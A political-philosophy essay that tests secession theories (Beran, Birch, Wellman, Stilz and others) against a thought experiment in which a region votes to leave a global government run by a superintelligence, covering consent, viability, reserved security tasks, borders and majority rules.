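Beran treats the right as defeasible. In 1984 he listed circumstances that may justify refusing a group that wants to secede:

1. The group is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of a state.
2. It won't let its own subgroups secede, even though they could.
3. It means to exploit or oppress a subgroup that can't secede in turn.
4. Its land doesn't lie on the state's border, so its departure would create an enclave.
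5. Its land is essential to the existing state's culture, economy or defence.
6. Its land holds a disproportionate share of the existing state's economic resources.

Freeman also reports a requirement that the new state respect the human rights of everyone who lives in it.

R is easily big enough, with about as many people as Canada. In the 1998 version of his theory, Beran asks whether a community can govern itself permanently and meet its members' basic needs, perhaps with development aid from other states, as long as it won't need aid forever. If R needed such aid, the only possible donor would be the government it had just left.

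The rule about subgroups makes as much sense against a global authority as against Canada or Spain. Pavlović explains in *Plebiscitary Theory of Secession* that a region's departure would be unjust if it broke this rule. District D voted 65% to stay, so R's government would lose its own claim to leave if it insisted on taking D along.

Beran's ban on oppression also applies here. D may be the only part of R where the authority's supporters form a majority, and many other supporters probably live scattered among people who voted to leave. These scattered supporters can't secede, but after R's independence they could emigrate if the authority admitted them, an option R's dissenters now lack. Beran also requires that R not mistreat those who stay. Ordinarily, neighbouring governments could watch for mistreatment and apply sanctions. Here only the authority could, and it would have its own reasons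 for finding fault with R.

The objection to enclaves can't apply to a global authority, because any region that left would be surrounded by it and the condition would forbid all secession. Beran had relaxed the condition by 1998. He imagined repeated votes in the former Yugoslavia producing small independent states inside larger ones, as well as pockets of one state's territory inside another, and he accepted the result. Only a practical requirement remains, that R and the authority let each other's people and goods pass.

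A region's land is less likely to be essential to the whole world than to a single country. A country might depend on its only port, but the world has thousands of ports. R's land would be essential only in unusual cases, for example if it contained most of the factories that make advanced chips, or a city sacred to people elsewhere. The authority might claim that it is useful because it covers the entire planet, so every square mile is essential. That would make the condition as sweeping as the ban on enclaves, and the authority would have to show what harm a gap in its coverage would do.

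R has more trouble meeting the condition about resources. It casts 0.5% of the world's ballots, but its net payment is 2% of the global fund. That suggests, though it doesn't prove, that R holds more than its share of the world's wealth. If Beran's condition simply forbids the rich to leave, R fails it, but so would almost any region of a wealthy country, because the comparison is with all of humanity. Only poor regions could then secede from a global authority, and they are the least able to run a state.

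A more plausible version of the condition would require that the rest of the world could manage without R's contribution, or that R pay something when it leaves. *Secession and Political Capacity* describes Beran's fairness constraints as more demanding than a requirement that both sides can still govern, and agrees with him that something more demanding is needed. So R can't avoid the issue by pointing out that the global fund would survive the loss of 60 billion dollars.

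### Birch's narrower right

Anthony Birch answered Beran the same year in "Another Liberal Theory of Secession". He thought liberals could defend secession, but only if the region had a grievance. On his account, a region may leave if it was brought into the state by force and its people have continued to refuse full consent. It may also leave if the government has seriously failed to protect the basic rights and security of the region's people, if the democratic system has failed to safeguard the region's legitimate interests, or if the government has broken a bargain meant to protect a region that could be outvoted. Freeman counts him among the remedial theorists.

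Beran replied in "More Theory of Secession" (1988) and didn't give up the wider right. Freeman, who cites that article among others, reports that Beran thinks no other theory of national self-determination is open to liberals. On Beran's premises, Birch mistakes some urgent reasons for leaving for the only ones, because a well-treated region that no longer wants to belong is still an unwilling member. The main question is whether a fair vote in the larger unit can replace the smaller unit's consent. Something must have gone wrong before a region can leave if elections are enough to make a government legitimate, but not if elections bind only people who have agreed to take part in a common state.

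Birch's rules might also allow R to leave. Its people refused at the founding and again ten years later, which looks like a continuing refusal. It is less clear that anyone used force. If outvoting a country and then governing it counts as force, R meets his test, and Beran and Birch reach the same result for different reasons. They would disagree about a region that voted for the authority and later changed its mind, because Birch would tell it to stay.

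Critics usually object that a right as wide as Beran's has no stopping point, so states would break up into ever smaller pieces. Freeman lists four answers from Beran. Secession is almost never justified if it leads to war, although the blame falls on its opponents if they start the war. War aside, the liberal case for allowing secession outweighs the danger of fragmentation. Most groups will see that leaving isn't in their interest, and governments can reduce the demand by making enlightened concessions.

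Self-interest should deter secession more here than it does in Quebec or Scotland, because a region that leaves gives up direct access to the most capable government that has ever existed. The authority is less certain to offer concessions, because it wouldn't be negotiating to avoid a destructive war.

### Leaving a government that treats people well

Webb thinks that Beran and other choice theorists run into difficulty when the state people want to leave is liberal. Suppose people may secede because they should direct their own lives. A liberal state already protects their freedom to associate, speak and live as they like, so they have no liberal reason to move its border. The right to secede then covers only people under illiberal governments, which is roughly the remedial theorists' view.

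The political theorist Chandran Kukathas holds that a liberal society is one that tolerates dissent and lets people leave. On this view, a region may secede from even the most liberal state and found an illiberal one, as long as its inhabitants can leave. Beran rejects this because he denies secession to groups that intend to oppress a trapped minority. Webb concludes that Beran ranks autonomy and equality above consent, and so returns to the theory that gives people in a liberal state no reason to secede.

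Some liberals would say that people need a culture of their own to make meaningful choices, and that a state reflecting that culture helps them. Webb replies that secession is expensive and that milder measures often work as well. Webb adds that most people belong to several groups at once, so giving each group its own state would force them to pick one identity over the rest.

Webb's dilemma is less damaging to Beran than it first appears, because a value can limit a right without being its foundation. Police may stop a street party to let an ambulance through, but that doesn't make emergency access the basis of freedom of assembly. Beran's ban on oppression also follows from his own premises, since it protects people who can't secede and whose membership wouldn't be voluntary. The requirement to respect everyone's human rights is harder to derive from consent. If every adult in R freely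 chose a harsh religious government, Beran would have to either allow it or admit, without much loss to his theory, that he cares about something besides voluntary membership.

Webb also asks why it should matter who governs people, provided they govern in a liberal way. That question is often hard to answer when one elected government replaces another. R's voters have a better answer than most secessionists, because they may object to being governed by a machine at all, and better policies from the machine would not meet that objection.

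### A longer list of conditions

Vaca and Artiga offer a recent defence of the choice theorists' position. They would let a group secede if it has suffered one of four wrongs or if it meets all of six conditions. The wrongs are the three on Buchanan's 2004 list, together with a state's failure to give its national minorities equal recognition. A group that has suffered none of them must satisfy the following:

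- It is an eligible group, which on the broadest view means any group able to form a viable state.
- The terms are fair to the state it leaves.
- The new state won't threaten the old one's security.
- The new state will respect basic rights and other standards of justice.
- It will give equal standing to the minorities inside it.
- The group decides democratically, using the existing state's procedure if there is one and otherwise a vote in its own territory.

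R probably meets the first and last of these, although turnout in its vote leaves room for argument. The security condition is unusual in R's case, because a global authority has little to fear from R's army but might reasonably fear that R would build or shelter a rival superintelligence.

District D does worse under this list than under Beran's. Vaca and Artiga would promise its people equal standing in the new state but don't say that D may stay out of that state. Equal standing is a poor substitute for keeping their current government, which 65% of them want.

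Vaca and Artiga also answer the objection that a region may not take territory with it because the land belongs to the country's whole people. In their example, everyone in a region votes to leave and 49% of the whole country approves. If the whole people must consent, the region has to stay, which they find hard to accept. R's position is more extreme, because even a unanimous R would barely affect a global vote on its departure. Vaca and Artiga think their opponents must show why only the whole people may decide. That is fair, but assigning the burden of proof to their opponents doesn't show that the land belongs to the region.

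The most serious doubt about the theory is how it gets used. Pavlović argues in *Examining Normative and Applicable Aspects of the Plebiscitary Theory of Secession* that the right is conceivable in theory but rarely applies in practice, and that nationalists and the foreign powers behind them more often use it as a pretext. A global authority would remove the foreign powers but not ambitious politicians in R.

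### A region that voted no

Beran thinks that people may dismiss their agent whenever they like, so even a region that had voted 90% for the authority could later leave. R's refusal at the founding therefore helps its case less than one might expect. Its case depends on what its people want now, so the time limits that are a problem for a claim about annexation don't apply.

The founding vote still matters because it shows that R never made a promise. Had R voted yes, the authority could say that other regions disarmed, or closed their own AI projects, because R had joined. Even someone who thinks consent is revocable might then expect R to give notice or compensate those regions for their losses. But R voted no, so it can say that it told everybody in advance that it did not agree.

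Turnout in R is evidence only that people cared, not that they agreed to accept the result, unless they were clearly told in advance that voting meant accepting it and had a real chance to stay out by not voting. When people have already joined a club, voting usually does commit them to the result, but the founding vote was about whether to have the club. Boycotting it would only have removed 13.6 million votes from the opposition.

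The 6.4 million people in R who voted for the authority did consent to it. On a strict view of individual consent, R's leaders have no more right to take them out than the world had to bring the others in. Beran can answer only by counting how many people would live in a mutually desired association, and by offering to let places like D stay.

### People who never voted

The 15 million people in R who aren't eligible to vote, most of them presumably children, had no say in either ballot, and within two decades they and their contemporaries will make up much of the electorate. Their parents' votes don't settle whether they consent, so unless someone asks them, neither the authority nor R's separatists can claim their support.

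After sixty years, the problem will no longer be limited to R. Most of the 2.48 billion people who approved the authority will also have died, so its rule over the regions that wanted it will rest on the consent of the dead. Ordinary states are already in this position, which is part of Mavri's case against consent theory.

A right to secede would partly solve this for the authority. If a region can leave and repeatedly chooses not to, its people's staying begins to count as consent. So an authority that wants to rule by consent has a reason to offer an exit, even if it expects no region to use it. But this helps only people whose neighbours agree with them. Someone who rejects the authority but lives in a contented region still has nowhere to go, unless an independent R admits her.

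Independence would raise the same question inside R. Children born there later will not have voted to leave, and some may want to rejoin. Beran would have to give them, or at least any district where they form a majority, the same right their parents used.

### Consent and a persuasive ruler

Any consent theorist will discount agreement obtained by threats or lies. Honest persuasion is a harder case. A superintelligence might tell voters nothing false and still win almost every argument, by finding the true considerations most likely to move each person. Political campaigns already try to do this, and nobody doubts that voters persuaded by a good leaflet have consented. But those voters can usually hear an equally skilled reply. According to Mavri, Daniel Philpott, another choice theorist, holds that people are free when they pursue ends they set for themselves, without force or persuasion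 by others. That standard is too strict for ordinary politics, since everyone picks up opinions from other people, but it better captures the worry about a ruler that no human can out-argue.

Beran's picture of the state as an agent offers a more usable standard. A lawyer whose client is thinking of dismissing him has a conflict of interest, even if his advice is good, and he should send her to someone else for a second opinion. The authority has the same conflict of interest when R votes on leaving. It could stay out of the campaign, or give R's voters access to an AI that it doesn't control. If it does neither, its supporters can't treat a vote to stay as strong evidence of consent.

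A vote to leave is harder to dismiss, because the authority had both the means and a motive to prevent it. The authority is unlikely to have shaped the opinions of the 60% who voted to leave, unless it secretly wanted R to go. Separatist politicians may also have had persuasive AI tools, which is a reason to look at how both sides campaigned. Support for the authority rose from 32% at the founding to 40% ten years later, but the totals don't show whether good government or skilful persuasion caused the rise. R's first vote took place before the authority governed anybody. Unless the people building the superintelligence had already used it to campaign, that vote is the best evidence of what R's people thought when nobody could manage their opinions.

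## Could the region govern itself? Wellman's theory

Christopher Wellman thinks a region may have a right to leave even if nobody wronged it and all its people once agreed to join. He thinks this depends on whether R could govern itself decently and whether the rest of the world could still do so without R.

Wellman's theory, like Beran's, is a choice theory. He published the argument in *A Defense of Secession and Political Self-Determination* (1995) and expanded it in the book *A Theory of Secession* (2005). In 2009, he and Andrew Altman made it part of a wider account of international justice.

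### What entitles a government to rule

Wellman, like Beran, starts from freedom of association. People choose whom to marry and where to worship, and a woman in an arranged marriage doesn't have that freedom just because she could leave a husband who mistreated her. But he thinks political association can't be equally free. A state must cover a continuous territory to keep the peace, which it couldn't do if householders could opt out one at a time. Many would opt out, because one person's taxes make no noticeable difference to public order. Each departure would make the state slightly less effective and give the next person more reason to leave.

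He also denies that citizens have consented to their governments, even by voting. A voter will live under coercive laws regardless of how she votes or whether she votes at all. Wellman compares her to a kidnap victim who does not agree to die just by preferring to be shot rather than stabbed. By this reasoning, even the 6.4 million people in R who voted for the authority did not bind themselves to it, because none of them could have chosen to be exempt.

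So a government's right to rule has to come from what it does. According to Lægaard's *Territorial Rights, Political Association, and Immigration* (2013), Altman and Wellman call a state legitimate if it is able and willing to protect its own people's human rights adequately and to respect everyone else's. They call these tasks the "requisite political functions". Wellman thinks such a state may coerce people who never agreed to its rule. His reason is that a bystander must help someone in serious danger when the burden is modest, and only a state can rescue everyone in a territory from life without one.

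This justification covers only the force that certain tasks require, so a government needs another argument for any other force it uses. Morris, in his review of *A Theory of Secession*, thinks Wellman's account justifies only the coercion needed to prevent certain harms, and can't see how it would cover subsidies for universities or public health care. Wellman himself argues in *Rights and Resistance* (2025) that people have rights that don't depend on any institution, and that their authority over their own affairs restricts what a state may require of them. A global authority that ran every school and hospital on Earth would need a separate justification for much of what it did.

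### From legitimacy to a right to leave

The right to secede follows in four steps:

1. A state may override people's choice of political partners only because its essential functions require it.
2. Self-determination keeps its value even when those functions outweigh it, so people should have as much of it as the functions allow.
3. Letting individuals opt out would destroy the functions, but moving a border between two groups that can each perform them would not.
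4. Where a border can move in this way, the state has no sufficient reason to refuse, and the border should follow the wishes of the people who live there.

Wellman assumes that self-determination is valuable and argues only that anyone who agrees should accept the rest of his theory. He thinks defenders of the state have wrongly supposed that they must choose between anarchy and existing borders.

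The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the theory to three conditions. A majority in the region must vote to leave, the region must be able and willing to set up a state that functions well, and its departure must not stop the remainder from functioning well. The last two are the viability conditions. Wellman adds that neither the change nor its result may interrupt the benefits of government, so a chaotic handover could defeat an otherwise successful claim.

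Wellman defends the right to secede without recommending its use, much as someone can support no-fault divorce and still think that too many couples separate. He suspects that most people would gain more if states formed closer unions, and he might well think R's voters were making a mistake.

Buchanan thinks a state that does its job is entitled to keep its territory. Wellman thinks even a legitimate state may have to give some up, because its legitimacy shows that it has the right to govern people who need it, and the people of R might not need it.

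### Parents and grown children

One objection is that R's people already govern themselves. Self-determination usually means freedom from outside interference and an equal say in government. Under the authority, R's citizens have the same vote as everyone else, and there is no outside power to interfere with them. It is hard to see why self-determination should also entitle them to withdraw.

The encyclopedia's answer comes from a comparison in Wellman's 2025 essays. Parents have authority over a child only as far as the child needs care, so they have more authority over a five-year-old than over a sixteen-year-old, and none over an adult. A mother loses her authority because her daughter grows up and can look after herself, not because the mother did anything wrong. In the same way, a state can be legitimate and still have no claim to rule a group that is able and willing to govern itself.

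The comparison suits a region that wants to leave a superintelligent government, because an adult can be independent of her parents without being wiser than they are. A mother who is a brilliant accountant has no right to run her thirty-year-old son's bank account, even if he would end up richer. If R was an independent democracy before the founding, it is more like an adult whose relatives have taken over her affairs than like a grown child.

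But a daughter who leaves home takes only herself, whereas R would take territory and 8 million voters who want to stay. The comparison doesn't explain why R is entitled to either.

### When the authority governs better

Suppose the AI's courts settle most cases within a week, its officials never take bribes, and its hospitals cure most cancers. An independent R would have slower courts, some corruption and ordinary medicine. If R had to govern as well as the authority, it couldn't leave.

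Wellman requires only that R govern adequately. On his account of legitimacy, a government may coerce people to save them from the dangers of having no adequate government. R's people would have an adequate government, so the authority can't appeal to those dangers to justify ruling them. The authority's better rule is a good reason for R to stay, but it doesn't justify forcing R to stay.

He also thinks a group's decisions about its own affairs deserve respect, even when overriding them would produce better results for the group or for everyone. According to Morris, Wellman argues that anyone who denies this cannot explain why it would be wrong to colonize a people if doing so improved their lives, or why people should have democracy if an undemocratic government would do better. Wellman and Altman give an example much like the imagined merger of France and Belgium. If most Americans voted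 to merge with Canada and most Canadians voted against it, annexing Canada would be wrong even if the United States could do it without disturbing the peace or violating any individual Canadian's rights.

It is less clear how good "adequate" has to be. Morris says we need to know what functions states must perform, and at what level, before we can tell which groups may secede. The standard could be anything from minimal to very demanding.

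The lowest standard, that R must keep order and protect basic rights, has two versions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a Hobbesian criterion for a state's territorial rights, which is peace and order, from a Kantian one, which is justice and legitimacy. A harsh but orderly R would meet only the Hobbesian criterion. Altman and Wellman are closer to the Kantian criterion because they require the protection of human rights. R would therefore have to protect those who voted to stay as well as those who voted to leave. If it did this before the founding, that is good evidence that it could do so again.

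**A full welfare state.** Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy worry that a minimal standard would let regions break up welfare states, which need more money than courts and police. Wellman could answer by counting the most important welfare rights as basic rights. R is rich enough to pay for pensions, schools and hospitals. The rest of the world would lose only 2% of the global fund, and most welfare programmes could continue after a cut of that size.

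However, people expect more of a welfare state over time. In 1950, no health service offered heart transplants, but a rich country that refused to provide them today would seem to be failing its citizens. If people come to expect the authority's medicine, the best hospitals of the 2020s will seem inadequate, and R would again have to match the authority. Defining adequacy by what people need, regardless of what the best government can supply, would avoid this.

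A harder case is a child in R who has a disease that the authority can cheaply cure, because the child didn't vote for independence. A government that let the child die on principle would not be adequate by any sensible standard. But R could buy the treatment, so the case is an objection to R's independence only if R refuses to buy it. If the authority refused to sell it, the authority would be causing the failure it cited as a reason for keeping R.

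**The best government available.** This standard would forbid a region to leave any state that governed it better than it could govern itself. The same reasoning would let any well-run state annex a badly run one, which Altman and Wellman's example about Canada is meant to rule out. Wellman can't accept this standard without giving up the value of self-determination, which his argument assumes.

Others might accept it. Morris thinks the case for democracy rests largely on its results, and he doesn't believe its other merits would always outweigh those of a less democratic system that promised better results. He points out that republics already give power to central banks and high courts. Someone who agreed with him could say that a region gives up little by governing itself when the alternative is a slightly better-run neighbour, but that a superintelligence might save tens of thousands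 of lives a year in R. Wellman accepts that the reasons for self-determination can be outweighed, so he can't simply dismiss this argument. His best reply is that R's people would bear the loss themselves and are entitled to choose it. That is more convincing for the 12 million who voted to leave than for the 8 million who didn't, or for the children.

| Standard of adequacy | Could R meet it? | Could the remainder meet it without R? |
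|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | Yes, if R protects its dissenters too | Yes, except perhaps for tasks that must cover everyone |
| Full welfare state | Probably, unless the standard rises with the authority's performance | Probably, with 2% less money and the same exception |
| Best government available | No | Yes, with the same exception |

### Losing the ability to govern

R is large enough to govern itself, but ten years of government by a superintelligence could leave it without people who know how to run a country. If the AI has operated the courts, the water supply and the payments system since the founding, R's judges and engineers may have retired without training successors.

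The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* raises a similar problem for any theory that gives territory only to groups able to govern it. Many groups lack that ability because others took it from them, and it seems perverse to hold this against them. Margaret Moore responds that outsiders have a duty to help such groups, but for R the only outsider is the authority.

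Wellman asks whether secession would leave R "in a position" to perform the functions of government. A reasonable test is what R could do after a well-organized transition, not immediately after seceding. Otherwise, an authority could keep every region permanently by making it dependent. A transition of several years would also meet his requirement that the change not interrupt essential services.

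AI could have the opposite effect on very small groups. Wellman answers the worry about endless fragmentation by arguing that the fewer people and resources a group has, the less likely it is to be able to run a state. That was a safe assumption in 2005, but it would no longer hold if a town of 5,000 people could buy software capable of running its courts, clinics and tax office. The viability conditions would then stop far fewer groups from leaving.

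### Tasks that must cover everyone

R seems to meet the condition about the remainder easily. It has 40 million people in a world of billions, and no one elsewhere would lose a police force or a court if it left. But the exception in the table could stop R and every other region from leaving. Wellman wrote about ordinary states, so applying his condition to a global authority takes some inference.

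A global authority can achieve some of its goals without every region. If R left and ignored the authority's limits on carbon emissions, everyone else's cuts would still achieve nearly all of their purpose. But an effort to prevent the construction of catastrophic weapons could fail because of one region. A laboratory in R that made an engineered virus, or a data centre there that trained an uncontrollable superintelligence, could kill people everywhere, however well the authority policed the rest of the planet.

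Protecting people from mass death is surely one of the functions that justify having a government. If the authority can't protect the remainder while R is outside its control, R's departure leaves the remainder unable to perform an essential function, and Wellman's condition fails. The same is true of any other territory large enough to hide a laboratory. Under a theory that looked generous to secessionists, no region could then ever leave a global authority, even if the region voted unanimously to leave and had an excellent plan for governing itself. Lowering the standard of adequacy doesn't help, since even the lowest standard includes security.

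Wellman's reasoning about individuals supports this conclusion. He accepts that one householder could leave without any discernible effect on public order, but he denies householders a right to leave because a general right would be ruinous. Regions normally differ from householders because a region that leaves provides its own public order. But if security against a certain weapon depends on the authority covering everyone, Wellman's reason for denying householders a right to leave also applies to regions.

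One reply is that everybody needs to be under the rule against such weapons, but this doesn't show that everybody needs the same government. Altman and Wellman require a legitimate state to respect the rights of outsiders, so an independent R would have to police its own laboratories. The authority would need to show that R's policing wasn't good enough.

R might be able to govern itself. Suppose its inspectors had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of missing a secret weapons programme. The world might accept that risk from one region. If 200 regions left and each ran the same risk independently, the chance that at least one programme went undetected would be about 18% a year. These figures are invented, but they show why a standard of policing that is adequate for burglary may be far too low for engineered viruses. They also show that the remainder condition depends on how many regions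 leave, so judging R alone could be misleading.

### Leaving for every other purpose

Wellman's argument limits a government's power to what its essential tasks require, so the need to control certain weapons everywhere wouldn't justify controlling everything in R. Preventing someone from building an engineered virus might require inspecting laboratories and controlling a few materials, but not setting R's income tax or deciding what its schools teach. By the same reasoning that blocks full withdrawal, R could therefore withdraw for every purpose except the tasks that must cover everyone.

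This extends Wellman's theory, since he describes secession as a "political divorce" that leaves two states. But it seems to follow from his premises, because his comparison with parents already allows authority to shrink by degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on territory also treats territorial rights as a bundle that can be split up, and concludes that each right needs its own justification. Members of the European Union make most of their own laws, but those in the Schengen area don't check passports at their shared borders. Canadian provinces run schools, hospitals and roads without controlling their borders.

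Lægaard argues that a state can usually keep order and protect human rights without a general right to exclude immigrants, contrary to David Miller's claim that a state can't exercise authority over its territory without controlling who enters it. Enormous migration might overwhelm a state, but that would justify controls only in those circumstances. The global authority would likewise have to defend each power it wanted to keep in R by showing that the shared task would fail without it.

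The encyclopedia makes a similar point with the example of three Indigenous peoples who live along a river and each want their own political institutions. They need common rules about the water but can agree on them by treaty, so depending on the same river doesn't oblige them to form one state.

Partial withdrawal differs from autonomy within the order, although someone might call it that and deny that R has seceded at all. An autonomous region has only the powers that the authority gives it, whereas after partial withdrawal R has every power except those the authority keeps. R therefore wins any dispute about a subject that the agreement doesn't mention, and the authority couldn't take R's powers back by changing its own law.

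The main danger is that the reserved tasks will expand. An AI that must prevent the building of a rival superintelligence may begin to monitor every large computer in R, then the electricity supply, then the university courses that train engineers. Each step might help a little, but an authority that could inspect everything and intervene whenever it saw a risk would still govern R in practice, whatever the treaty said.

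Under Wellman's test, a power must be necessary, not merely helpful. The authority's intelligence counts in R's favour, because a more capable inspector should be able to use less intrusive methods. If a human agency would have to search every laboratory in R to find a dangerous one, a superintelligence may be able to find it from the sales records of a few specialized machines. An authority that claimed to be far more capable than any human government, and also to need far more power, would have to explain why it needed that power.

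The reserved tasks could also limit R's ability to govern itself. If R may not train or run the most advanced AI, it can't use that AI to do what the authority did. That might rule out independence for a town that depended on such AI, but R has enough people to run a state without it.

Partial withdrawal may be impossible for some tasks. If preventing a catastrophe required controlling nearly all of life in R, Wellman would have to say that R must stay. Nobody has shown that any actual task requires this much control.

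### Why this land?

All of this assumes that R's majority may take R's land if it can govern there. Wellman defends the assumption by arguing that the existing state has a claim to the land because it needs the land to perform its functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the state can perform them without R, and R's majority would rather govern itself, the state's claim is at least open to being overridden.

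But weakening the authority's claim doesn't give the land to R. If being able and willing to govern a place were enough to gain title to it, a neighbouring region that had excellent administrators and wanted to govern R would have as good a claim as R's own people. Philosophers call this the particularity problem, and Buchanan's theory faces it too.

Philosophers who base territory on justice have struggled since Kant to explain why a state governs one place and not another. Kant thought people living near each other must accept a common authority. According to the encyclopedia's entry on territory, his reasoning seems to lead to one government for the whole world, although he opposed a world state. A global authority avoids the problem because it governs everywhere and has no rivals, so only the region that wants to leave has to explain why a particular piece of land is its own.

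Morris has a related doubt. He can see how someone might be entitled to stop killers and bandits, but not how doing so gives them authority over everyone in a territory. This doubt applies to the authority as much as to R. Morris says it may make people more sympathetic to secession, since a state that can't justify its own right to rule is in a weak position to demand that others justify theirs.

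Altman and Wellman answer the particularity problem by arguing that political communities have a right of self-determination, which their members hold jointly. Their main evidence is the Canadian example. Lægaard objects that the example proves less than they think, because a duty not to interfere with legitimate states is enough to explain why the annexation would be wrong. He is criticising their defence of immigration controls, but the objection applies to secession too. The example supports R's complaint about the founding if R was an independent state at the time, but it doesn't show that a province may become independent.

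*The Irrelevance of History* defends a purely functional theory against both problems, arguing that it can explain, without relying on history, why it matters that one particular state governs a territory and what is wrong with annexation. Even if that is right, the reasons for one particular state to govern R may favour the authority, which already governs it.

### Living there

A more promising reply is that R's people have a special connection to R because they live there. Wellman uses a modest version of this idea. He thinks each person has "a preinstitutional right not to be displaced from the land she not unjustly occupies". This right counts against the ambitious neighbour if it wants to move people out. It does little against the authority, which isn't displacing anyone. R's people could keep their homes and farms under its rule.

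Anna Stilz and Margaret Moore have stronger accounts of occupancy. Both think that to occupy a place, people must have built their lives around it and come to it without pushing anyone else out. Stilz thinks individuals hold the right of occupancy, and Moore thinks groups hold some occupancy rights too, because of their shared projects. Neither thinks occupancy alone gives a group the right to govern. Both also require collective self-determination, and Stilz requires basic justice as well.

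With these additions, Wellman could say that R's people have a better claim than their neighbour because R is where they have their work, families and institutions. He could also borrow Stilz's idea that a government should reflect the shared will of the people it governs, and argue that R's vote shows its people no longer share a political will with the rest of the world.

Stilz, in *Nations, states, and territory*, gives four conditions for a state's right to its territory. The state must run an effective system of property law there, its subjects must have a legitimate claim to occupy the land, it must protect basic rights and provide for political participation, and it must not be a usurper. The global authority plainly meets the first two conditions in R, and it meets the third as long as people can still take part in governing it. Whether it is a usurper depends on whether it took R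 from a legitimate state, so using Stilz's conditions brings back the question about annexation that Wellman's theory had seemed to avoid.

According to the encyclopedia, Stilz's conditions also may not transfer so easily. She explains how a state can acquire land that nobody else has a valid claim to, but taking land from a state with a valid claim may require more. In R's case, the authority could say that its claim was valid until the vote and that a vote can't cancel it.

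Occupancy can also support the case against secession. We usually think that citizens who may move freely within a state have a right to live anywhere in it. If the authority allows free movement, billions of people could say that R is part of their territory too, and that secession would take it from them. The encyclopedia replies that people who live in R and have built their lives there have a stronger claim than people who merely could have moved there. That seems right when comparing a fisherman in R with a stranger on another continent, but it is less clear when the person outside R grew up there, works elsewhere, means to return and had no vote.

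If a region needs a deep connection to its land before it may leave, a majority's wish for independence no longer gives it a right to leave, and Wellman's theory becomes more like the nationalist theories he rejects. The requirement is still worth adding, because without some such connection he has no good answer to the neighbour. It would make little difference to R if most of its families have lived there for generations, but it would count against a region full of recent arrivals, however competent they were.

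Occupancy also does not determine exactly where a border should go. Moore concedes that her principle identifies only the heartlands of groups, and that drawing borders between them requires a further principle, such as consent or convention. Most voters in the coastal district D want to stay. People there have built their lives in D, some of them probably across the whole of R, and they may be as attached to the place as the people inland who want to leave.

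## Who votes, and how large a majority is enough?

In the vote on leaving, 60% of R's voters chose independence, but 65% of the voters in its coastal district, D, chose to keep the authority. D has to leave if its ballots count as part of R's, but it stays if they count separately. Someone has to choose between the two counts, just as the authority's founders chose to add R's ballots to the world's.

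### The boundary problem

A majority can settle a question for a group only after someone has decided who belongs to it. Five friends can choose a restaurant by majority vote, but three of them can't decide where a stranger at the next table will eat. They also can't settle by vote whether she belongs to their group, because they would first have to decide whether she may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who gave it its best-known statement in 1983, concluded for this reason that democratic methods can't solve it.

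The authority won 62% of the founding vote, but that result binds R only if the whole world already formed one electorate. A preliminary vote would not have settled whether it did. A world majority would probably have favoured a single electorate and a majority in R would probably have rejected it, so the organisers would still have had to decide beforehand how to count the votes.

R's leaders have the same problem with D. If they argue that a larger population can't vote a smaller one into a state, D's people can use that argument against R. If they argue that D is part of R and must accept R's decision, the authority can reply that R is part of the world and must accept the world's decision. To leave the authority and keep D, they need a reason that doesn't depend on counting votes, for example that R was once a state and D lawfully belonged to it.

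The authority also can't consistently defend D's wish to stay by saying that local majorities decide while keeping R in against the will of R's majority. It can say that R has no right to leave, but that if R does leave, D has the same right to stay.

Some democrats would give a vote to everybody whom a decision affects. This principle supports a worldwide vote at the authority's founding, because a superintelligence affects everyone on Earth. But it supports a worldwide vote only on superintelligence, since most of what a government does in R affects hardly anyone elsewhere. It also gives equal votes to people with very unequal stakes. If R stopped paying its 60 billion dollars a year, people elsewhere would each lose between 7 and 8 dollars a year, while R's people would change their government. Robert Goodin, who defends the principle, accepts that it would give nearly everyone a vote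 on nearly everything.

### How each theory chooses the voters

Buchanan, Beran and Wellman each stop the regress with something other than a vote.

Under Buchanan's theory, the right to leave belongs to the people the government has wronged, and a ballot only shows whether they want to use it. If the authority had persecuted people inland and left the coast alone, only the inland population, and not D, would have a claim. If the wrong was the annexation of an independent R, the claim covers the whole of the old state, including D. R's best argument for leaving under Buchanan's theory is therefore also its leaders' best argument for keeping D. That argument is awkward to make to D's people, since 70% of them voted for the event that supposedly wronged them.

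Beran lets any territorial community call a vote, and then lets any community inside it do the same. This gives some protection against boundaries drawn to get a particular result, because a district on the wrong side can hold its own vote.

Wellman looks for groups that can govern themselves without ruining the state they leave. R probably qualifies, but so do R without D, R combined with a willing neighbour, and perhaps either half of R. D cast a tenth of R's ballots at the founding, so it may have about 4 million inhabitants, roughly as many as Croatia, and could probably run a state too. Since many overlapping groups can meet his conditions, Wellman needs some other way to choose among them.

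Governments have usually relied on existing borders. When colonies became independent, and when Yugoslavia broke up, other governments mostly treated the old administrative borders as international ones. This practice prevents anyone from redrawing a border after seeing the polls, but it would give D to R. It would also give a global authority an easy way to prevent secession. Because the authority draws the administrative map, it could divide R among three provinces, each with a loyal majority, long before anyone called a vote.

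The fairest starting point for R is probably its border before the founding, because neither side drew it with this dispute in mind. D could then vote separately on whether to withdraw with R.

### Sixty per cent of what?

Whether R's vote to leave passes depends on the voting rule. The 12 million votes to leave were a clear majority of those cast, but they were half a million short of a majority of R's 25 million electors. A two-thirds majority of the votes cast would have required 13.3 million.

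If D stays behind and again cast 2 million ballots, 11.3 million of the 18 million ballots in the rest of R, or 62.8%, were for leaving. The table also assumes that turnout in D matched turnout elsewhere in R.

| Rule | R as a whole | R without D | The founding vote, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the change | 12 million of 20 million (60%) | 11.3 million of 18 million (62.8%) | 2.48 billion of 4 billion (62%) |
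| More than half of votes cast | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| More than half of electors | Fails (48%) | Passes by about 50,000 votes (50.2%) | Fails, if every adult counts as an elector |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The world has more than 5 billion adults, so 2.48 billion is less than half of them. If the authority now required two-thirds of R's voters, or a majority of R's electors, to approve withdrawal, it would be holding R to a standard that its own founding didn't meet. R's original vote against the authority, at 68%, did meet the two-thirds standard.

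Governments have used all of these rules in real votes. In 1979, 51.6% of Scottish voters supported a devolved assembly, but the law required yes votes from 40% of the electorate, and only about 33% had voted yes. The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis lets Nevis secede with two-thirds of the votes, but in 1998 only about 62% voted to leave, so Nevis stayed. Montenegro needed 55% to leave its union with Serbia in 2006 and got 55.5%.

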